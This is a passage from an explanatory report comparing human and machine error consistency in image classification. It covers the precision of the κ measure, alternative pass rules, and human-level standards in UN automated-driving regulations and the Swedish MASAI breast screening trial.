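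The 17 datasets fell into two groups. On five of them (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue conflict and blur), people were more robust than the networks, and more accurate networks made more human-like errors. On the other twelve, the best networks beat people, and more accurate networks did not have a higher κ. The ceiling on κ would produce some of this pattern by itself. As a network that is worse than people improves, it gets closer to their accuracy, which raises the ceiling, whereas one that is already better moves further away, which lowers it.

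Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks share errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same training pictures. On line drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two different designs both trained on ImageNet, had a κ of 0.68. Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of artworks, had a κ of only 0.10. The difference between the pairs was much smaller on silhouettes (0.71 and 0.67, respectively), so training data can't be the whole explanation.

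### How precise the measure is

The 2020 study gave confidence intervals for its average values of κ, but the 2021 study gave none. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, calculated the missing intervals by bootstrapping. This method resamples the test pictures thousands of times, keeping the two observers' results for each picture together, and recalculates κ each time. The middle 95% of the values form the confidence interval.

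They also gave κ a more concrete meaning. Imagine a machine that copies the person's result, right or wrong, on a share *q* of the pictures. On the rest it is right as often as the person, but independently. The two results then match on all the copied pictures and, by chance, on a share *c*<sub>exp</sub> of the others:

$$c_{\text{obs}}=q+(1-q)\,c_{\text{exp}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \kappa=\frac{q-q\,c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}=q$$

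A κ of 0.44 therefore means that the machine behaves as if it had copied 44% of its successes and failures from the person. This holds only when the two are equally accurate. Otherwise, κ is *q* multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies. The factor is 1 when people get exactly half the pictures right, so Klein and colleagues recommend choosing pictures of about that difficulty when comparing models of different accuracy. As a practical rule, they suggest at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, never above 90%.

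With 400 trials and a true κ of 0.5, their simulated intervals were still about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the whole difference between people and machines in the 2021 study. The intervals are even wider when accuracy is high, because κ then depends on only a few errors. The next table gives the number of pictures needed for an interval 0.2 wide when κ is 0.5 and both observers are equally accurate, calculated with a standard large-sample formula.

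| Accuracy of both observers | Pictures needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 380 |
| 90% | 800 |
| 95% | 1,500 |
| 99% | 7,300 |

At the Tübingen pace of about 2.2 seconds per trial, one person would need four and a half hours without a break to label 7,300 images. κ is uninformative when either observer makes no errors, because it is 0 if only one observer is perfect and undefined if both are.

Error consistency is least precise in the human-tolerated range, where a classifier must meet a safety requirement, because people do about as well there as on clear pictures and so make few mistakes. A tester could get better estimates from heavily degraded pictures, but Xu and colleagues found that the ranking of models changes with difficulty, so those estimates would be weak evidence about mildly degraded ones. Older convolutional networks made fairly human-like errors on mildly altered pictures, but their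 κ fell to almost zero under strong blur and noise. Vision transformers made the least human-like errors of any group on the milder pictures and some of the most human-like on the harder ones.

When Klein and colleagues applied their method to the 2021 data, the results still supported the main finding that people were more consistent with one another than any model was with people. Differences between models were much less certain, and every model's interval overlapped with that of its neighbour in the ranking. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the original ranking and the resampled ones was 0.88, so about 94% of the pairs of models kept their order. (The paper gives 88%, but τ is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap.) On Brain-Score, a public benchmark that uses the same human data to rank networks by their resemblance to the brain, a version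 of CLIP came first, and any of the top ten could have been second.

Resampling deals only with chance and can't remove the limit that unequal accuracies place on how high κ can go. Klein and colleagues point out that people's accuracies are closer to one another than to the models', so some of the gap between people and machines would appear even if both found the same images difficult.

### Three pass rules on the same models

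A requirement could take account of individual pictures without using κ if it were defined as a correct answer on every picture that most people recognise. The standard has to be "most people" because a single person is too erratic. If two people each got 900 of 1,000 pictures right and had a κ of 0.33, as on the cue conflict pictures, each would fail on about 60 that the other recognised.

An invented example compares this rule with two others, correctness preservation (no drop from the model's own accuracy on clear pictures) and accuracy at or above the human curve. Suppose people get 95% of clear pictures right. Of 1,000 frosted pictures, everybody recognises the 900 easy ones, while only 40% of people recognise each of the other 100. The average person then gets 94% of the frosted pictures right. The last column of the table gives κ between each model and a typical person on the frosted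 pictures.

| Model | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, frosted | Easy frosted pictures missed | No drop | At or above human curve | Every easy picture right | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 96% | 0 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 0.45 |
| B | 99% | 96% | 36 | Fail | Pass | Fail | 0 |
| C | 80% | 80% | 180 | Pass | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| D | 90% | 90% | 0 | Pass | Fail | Pass | 0.73 |

The no-drop rule gives the strangest results. It rejects both models that are 96% accurate in frost and accepts a model that is wrong on 20% of pictures in any weather. Even with a generous margin of 2 points, it would reject models A and B. Like prediction preservation, it needs to be combined with a minimum accuracy.

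The human-curve rule separates good models from poor ones, but models A and B both pass it, although B misses 36 pictures that everybody recognises. B fails the rule about easy pictures, but model D passes that rule despite failing on all 100 difficult pictures, including the 40 or so that a typical driver would get right. Only model A passes both rules, and a machine that replaces a driver should probably have to do the same.

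The κ column shows why error consistency would make a bad pass mark. Model D has the highest κ because it fails on exactly the pictures that people find hard. Model A gets every picture right that D does, plus 60 of the hard ones, yet its κ is lower. If A learned to recognise the remaining 40, its κ would fall to 0.

Applying the rule about easy pictures requires knowing which pictures most people recognise, and a few answers per picture give only a rough idea. The 2022 car study by Hu and colleagues had five people judge each altered copy. If only 40% of all people recognise a picture, at least three out of five will still do so about 32% of the time, so about 32 of the 100 difficult pictures in the example would count as easy. Requiring all five to be right would cut this to about one. Guessing adds to the problem in a two-way choice between "car" and "not car", because five people who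 are all guessing will include a correct majority half the time.

Requiring a model to get every easy picture right also makes the rule stricter as the test grows. A model that misses one easy picture in 1,000 has a 90% chance of passing a test with 100 easy pictures and a 5% chance with 3,000. The developer should instead set a maximum acceptable miss rate in advance and use enough pictures to show that the model stays below it. Even zero misses on 900 pictures would rule out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 0.33%.

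The rule also helps keep mislabeled images from counting against the model. Geirhos and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet's labels are plainly wrong. Most people will usually disagree with a wrong label, so the image is dropped from the test.

### Models that grow more accurate and less human-like

For some years, better networks were also better models of primate vision. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reports that the best networks, which have reached human-level accuracy, are now getting worse as models of primate vision on three neural and behavioural datasets. The paper argues that developers can still build networks that see in a more human way, but that more training data from the internet will not be enough to produce them.

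*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. One test used 80 of the 160 silhouettes from the 2020 study and the answers of the same ten people. People got 71.9% right, and 34 of the models did better. The average κ between two people was 0.489, and only four of those 34 models agreed with people that closely: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Xu and colleagues had found no model that came close to the agreement between people, but their models were older and their pictures covered many kinds of distortion.

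Some newer models moved away from people. The table compares two pairs of Claude models.

| Model | Silhouettes right (of 80) | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65 | 0.329 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61 | 0.471 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66 | 0.319 |

The gains in accuracy amount to three and five pictures out of 80, so they could easily be luck, and with so few pictures the values of κ are imprecise too. Across all 45 models, contrary to the paper's title, the more accurate ones tended to be slightly more consistent with people (a rank correlation of 0.38), largely because the weakest models did badly on both measures. The 23 commercial models lean the other way, with an average κ of 0.41 for the twelve that got more than 80% right and 0.45 for the other eleven.

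A model can also become less human-like by becoming more accurate, which is not a safety problem. Athreya and Malladi counted how often each model gave the most common answer among the ten people, whether or not it was correct. Opus 4.6 did so on 65 silhouettes and was correct on 62. Opus 4.7 did so on only 55 but was correct on 65, so on at least ten silhouettes it was right where the most common human answer was wrong.

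### Whether a machine should fail like a person

The argument against requiring classifiers to make human-like errors is that human errors are worth avoiding. Drivers overlook pedestrians in dark clothing at night, and a machine that overlooked the same pedestrians would score well on error consistency but lose one of the main advantages of replacing the driver. The measure comes from research on whether neural networks explain human vision, where reproducing human mistakes is a merit. Wichmann and Geirhos write in their review that a model can be great for one purpose and poor for another.

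Different errors can also be an advantage when a person and a machine work together. If each recognises 900 of 1,000 pictures, both fail on only 10 if their errors are independent, but on 50 if κ is 0.44. By the same calculation, a second network may be a poor backup. In the 2020 study, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 had a κ of 0.793 on line drawings. If that value held for two networks that were each 90% accurate, both would fail on about 81 pictures, so the second would correctly classify only 19 of the 100 that the first got wrong.

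One argument for preferring machines that fail on the same images as people is that their failures are easier to anticipate. A cyclist who knows that she is hard to see at dusk switches on a light and keeps her distance, but at noon on an empty road she assumes that the driver has seen her. If a machine misses her then, nobody has taken precautions. When a classifier fails in thick fog, as people do, engineers can forbid the car to drive in thick fog, but they can't write such a restriction for failures scattered over images that look ordinary. A person who supervises the machine may also stop checking the easy cases and so miss the machine's errors on them, which removes the benefit of independent errors.

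Xu and colleagues similarly argue that a model with human-like errors is more predictable. They also think it probably relies on visual features that degrade gradually, as human vision does, instead of failing suddenly under one kind of distortion. Both claims are reasonable, but their study compares patterns of errors and doesn't test whether people can foresee a model's mistakes. An experiment could test this by showing volunteers altered pictures and asking them to predict which ones the machine will get wrong. People who had worked with a machine for a few weeks might well learn its odd failures, in which case human-like errors would matter less.

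The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The argument that machine errors should not surprise people mostly concerns images that people find easy, while the argument against copying human errors mostly concerns images they find hard. Requiring a classifier to get the easy images right and reach a minimum accuracy on the rest satisfies both sides, and does not reward it for failing where people fail.

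Accuracy and κ do not show what kind of mistake a machine makes on a difficult picture. On mildly altered pictures, Xu and colleagues found that people who were wrong often chose the same wrong label, apparently because the damaged picture suggested one particular alternative. A self-driving car that mistakes a distant van for a truck, as a person might, will probably still brake, but it may not if it mistakes the van for a cloud. For difficult pictures, a developer should therefore count dangerous confusions separately, whether or not people make them too.

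## Human pass marks in vehicle rules and a breast screening trial

A self-driving car may mislabel a van and still brake because its radar has detected something solid, or it may label the van correctly and brake too late, so the classifier's label alone does not determine whether the car stops. Two human standards from outside the laboratory therefore apply to results, which are crashes for vehicles and missed cancers for breast screening.

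### The simulated driver in Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs systems that keep a vehicle in its lane at up to 130 km/h without input from the driver. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. They must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful human driver" avoids it.

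When another car cuts in from the next lane, the simulation has four steps.

1. The driver ignores the other car until it has moved more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane.
2. If the two vehicles are then less than 2 seconds from colliding at their current speeds, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the vehicle starts to slow down.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², on a road with good grip.

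Suppose the automated vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car at 40 km/h. The gap shrinks by 6.4 m in the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, by 2.9 m while the braking builds up, and by 0.7 m before the speeds match. The simulated driver therefore needs 10 m. The crash counts as preventable if the gap was 12 m when the other car left its usual path, but not if it was 8 m.

A machine that starts braking after 0.5 seconds needs only about 6.4 m, so it could avoid the crash in the second case. The regulation's guidance on the driver model covers such cases, and the main text requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. The human level is therefore a minimum, but it is the only level for which the driver model gives numbers.

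The simulated driver is better than an average motorist because the figures describe someone who has driver-assistance technology and is always alert and attentive. The regulation also offers a second model, of a driver who anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it, with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s². The two models can lead to different classifications of the same cut-in, so even a precise legal definition leaves some choice over which careful driver a machine has to match.

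For cut-ins, the main text adds a fixed rule. Let *v* be the closing speed in metres per second. The system must avoid a slower car that cuts in at a steady speed if the time left before impact is more than

$$\frac{v}{2\times 6}+0.35\ \text{seconds}$$

at the moment when the car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² and the second for a delay. The rule applies only if the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In the example, the formula gives 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 m. If the movement became visible exactly 0.72 seconds earlier, the gap was then 8.5 m. The fixed rule would require the machine to avoid this crash, although the first simulated driver, who needs 10 m, would not.

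None of these numbers measures how well the driver sees. The first simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk in both clear air and fog, unless engineers add light or weather to the model. The regulation deals with poor visibility partly by limiting the system to a speed that its sensors and the conditions allow. With the delay and braking from the fixed rule, a car that can detect a stationary vehicle about 121 m ahead can stop in time from 130 km/h. If fog cuts that distance to 60 m, the car has to slow to about 89 km/h.

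### The 2026 rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted broader rules for systems that perform the whole driving task. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions of the rules. One binds the countries that apply it, which will probably include Japan and the members of the European Union. The other is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to adopt.

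The binding version, draft UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties of the draft on 30 July. The regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest it can do so is the end of January 2027.

The British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which the draft calls a general concept. Manufacturers have to argue in a safety case, a structured document with claims and evidence, that their system reaches this level. A proposed amendment to the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would also require them to explain how they determined what a competent and careful driver does, and would not favour any single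 approach.

The new rules therefore cover far more than cut-ins and sudden braking, but they no longer provide a common numerical standard. One manufacturer might simulate a reference driver, while another might list the behaviours of a good driver and show that its vehicles display them. Authorities' definitions also differ. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering how to assess lane-keeping systems, defines the careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, a standard well above what most licensed drivers would meet.

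### The Swedish breast screening trial

In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this procedure or an AI-supported one. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and helped the radiologists read them. The trial therefore compared two ways of organising radiologists' work and did not set a pass mark for the software alone.

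Gommers and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which cause symptoms after a clear screening result and before the next planned screening. These cancers tend to be aggressive, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Radiologists missed some, but others were invisible on the mammogram or had not yet developed.

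In the table, sensitivity (the share of cancers found at screening) comes from the trial. The detection rates and specificity (the share of women without cancer who get a clear result) come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The interval cancer rates follow from the detection rates and the sensitivity.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
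| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a non-inferiority trial this is no obstacle, because the researchers only have to show that the new method isn't worse by more than a margin they fixed in advance. Let *R* be the new method's rate of interval cancers divided by the old one's, and let *M* be the margin. The test starts from the assumption that the new method is unacceptably worse,

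$$R\ge 1+M,$$

and the new method passes only if the data rule this out. In practice, the upper end of the confidence interval for *R* has to lie below 1 + *M*.

If half the women were in each group, the rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 94 without. A standard calculation then gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI support to 18% more. The next table applies a 20% margin to this result and two invented ones.

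| Trial | Interval cancers | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Swedish trial | 12% fewer | 35% fewer to 18% more | Pass |
| The same with a quarter of the women | 12% fewer | 51% fewer to 59% more | Fail |
| Twenty times as many women | 10% more | 3% to 17% more | Pass |

A small trial makes it harder for a new method to pass, whereas a small experiment widened the 2022 human limits for classifiers. In the last row, the new method passes although it is certainly somewhat worse, because the researchers decided beforehand, by setting the margin, that a loss of this size was acceptable, perhaps in exchange for less work. In the Swedish trial, AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial's result would have failed with a margin of 15%.

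Interval cancers are worth counting even though sensitivity shows a clearer gain, because finding cancers that would never have caused harm raises sensitivity but can't lower the rate of interval cancers. With AI support, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, yet interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, and most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some might never have caused harm, and finding those helps no one.

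The outcome itself has a weakness, because it includes cancers that nobody could have seen at screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software used in the trial correctly classifies about half of interval cancers. If the other half were invisible at screening, a new method that missed 40% more of the visible ones would raise the total number of interval cancers by only 20%. A margin that looks modest for all interval cancers can therefore allow a large increase in avoidable mistakes.

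### Testing the whole system or its eyesight

The lane-keeping regulation and the trial both concern what a whole system achieves, while the classifier requirements cover only one component. A car may be safe even if its classifier loses 5 points of accuracy in frost, because it slows down and also uses radar. Poor brakes may make a car unsafe even if its classifier meets every image requirement.

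Whole-system tests are also the only option for some new designs. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan proposed a plan for "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task, from perception to decisions. Such a model may never produce a label like "car". Without labels to compare, correctness preservation cannot be tested, but a human benchmark for crashes still applies.

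But neither the simulated driver nor the trial tests recognition across graded image changes, and overall results can hide a failure in rare conditions. Suppose that heavy frost affects 1% of journeys and that poor recognition triples the crash risk on those journeys. The overall risk rises by only 2%, which would take a huge amount of driving to detect. A test with artificially frosted pictures could reveal the problem in an afternoon. Similarly, a hospital with an older, noisier X-ray machine can't learn from the Swedish trial how much noise the software tolerates. The two kinds of test work best together, because image tests can find weaknesses before deployment and outcome data can later show whether those weaknesses matter.

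### Whether the human level is high enough

The Department for Transport has proposed that self-driving vehicles in Great Britain should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard too low. The department replies that it is above average, because average drivers include those who are drunk, distracted or careless. The 2022 and 2024 image experiments set a lower standard in this respect, since they used crowd workers' average answers.

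Some machines may already perform far above either level. The department cites research by Waymo, an American driverless taxi operator, that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. If that is right, a competitor could have more than six times as many such crashes per mile as Waymo and still match the human drivers in the comparison. The department cautions that the findings come from a single operator and may not hold for others.

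Sensors are another reason to require more than human performance. Radar can detect a vehicle in fog too thick for human eyes, but under a purely human limit, a car would not have to respond to the signal. Cameras can also record less than a driver sees. At dusk, a driver looking through the windscreen may see a pedestrian who barely shows up in the camera's picture. The image experiments did not measure this difference, because they gave people and classifiers the same photographs. A classifier could therefore match people on every photograph even if the car's camera recorded less than a driver would have seen.

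People who object that human level is too low are usually told that it was only meant as a minimum. Hu and colleagues proposed their limits as minimums, and the British draft describes its standard in the same way. The department decided against a higher standard because nobody has a measurable definition of one, and because waiting for better machines would delay the benefits of those already safer than average drivers. These are good reasons to start at the human level, but they are weaker as reasons to stay there. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) has called for regular reviews to make the minimum in European rules stricter over time. That seems the better policy, since data from the first fleets would show what is achievable.

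Raising the minimum score doesn't help if the score measures the wrong things. A program that declared every woman healthy would be as useless as one that always answers "not car", but it would make only about 7 errors per 1,000 women, all of them missed cancers. In the Swedish group without AI support, the radiologists made about 17, roughly 15 of them false alarms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that false alarms matter too, because they cause anxiety and unnecessary procedures. Screening therefore also needs a separate margin for each type of error.

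An average also hides how errors are distributed. Suppose human drivers and a self-driving model each overlook one cyclist in 10,000. Different drivers overlook different cyclists, so any one cyclist is rarely in danger. But if the model's errors all involve one unusual type of bicycle, every car that runs the model will overlook anyone riding one, every time. Similarly, if the screening software consistently scores one kind of tumour as low risk, every hospital that uses it will give those scans one reader instead of two.

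With a shared model, one repair can fix the whole fleet, but somebody has to notice the fault first. The British draft includes a principle against disproportionate increases in risk for any group of road users, which would justify separate minimum scores for cyclists, children or people in wheelchairs. But no list of groups will include every unusual bicycle. Manufacturers would probably discover a fault in classifying one only on the road, through the monitoring and reporting that the new UN rules require of them after approval.
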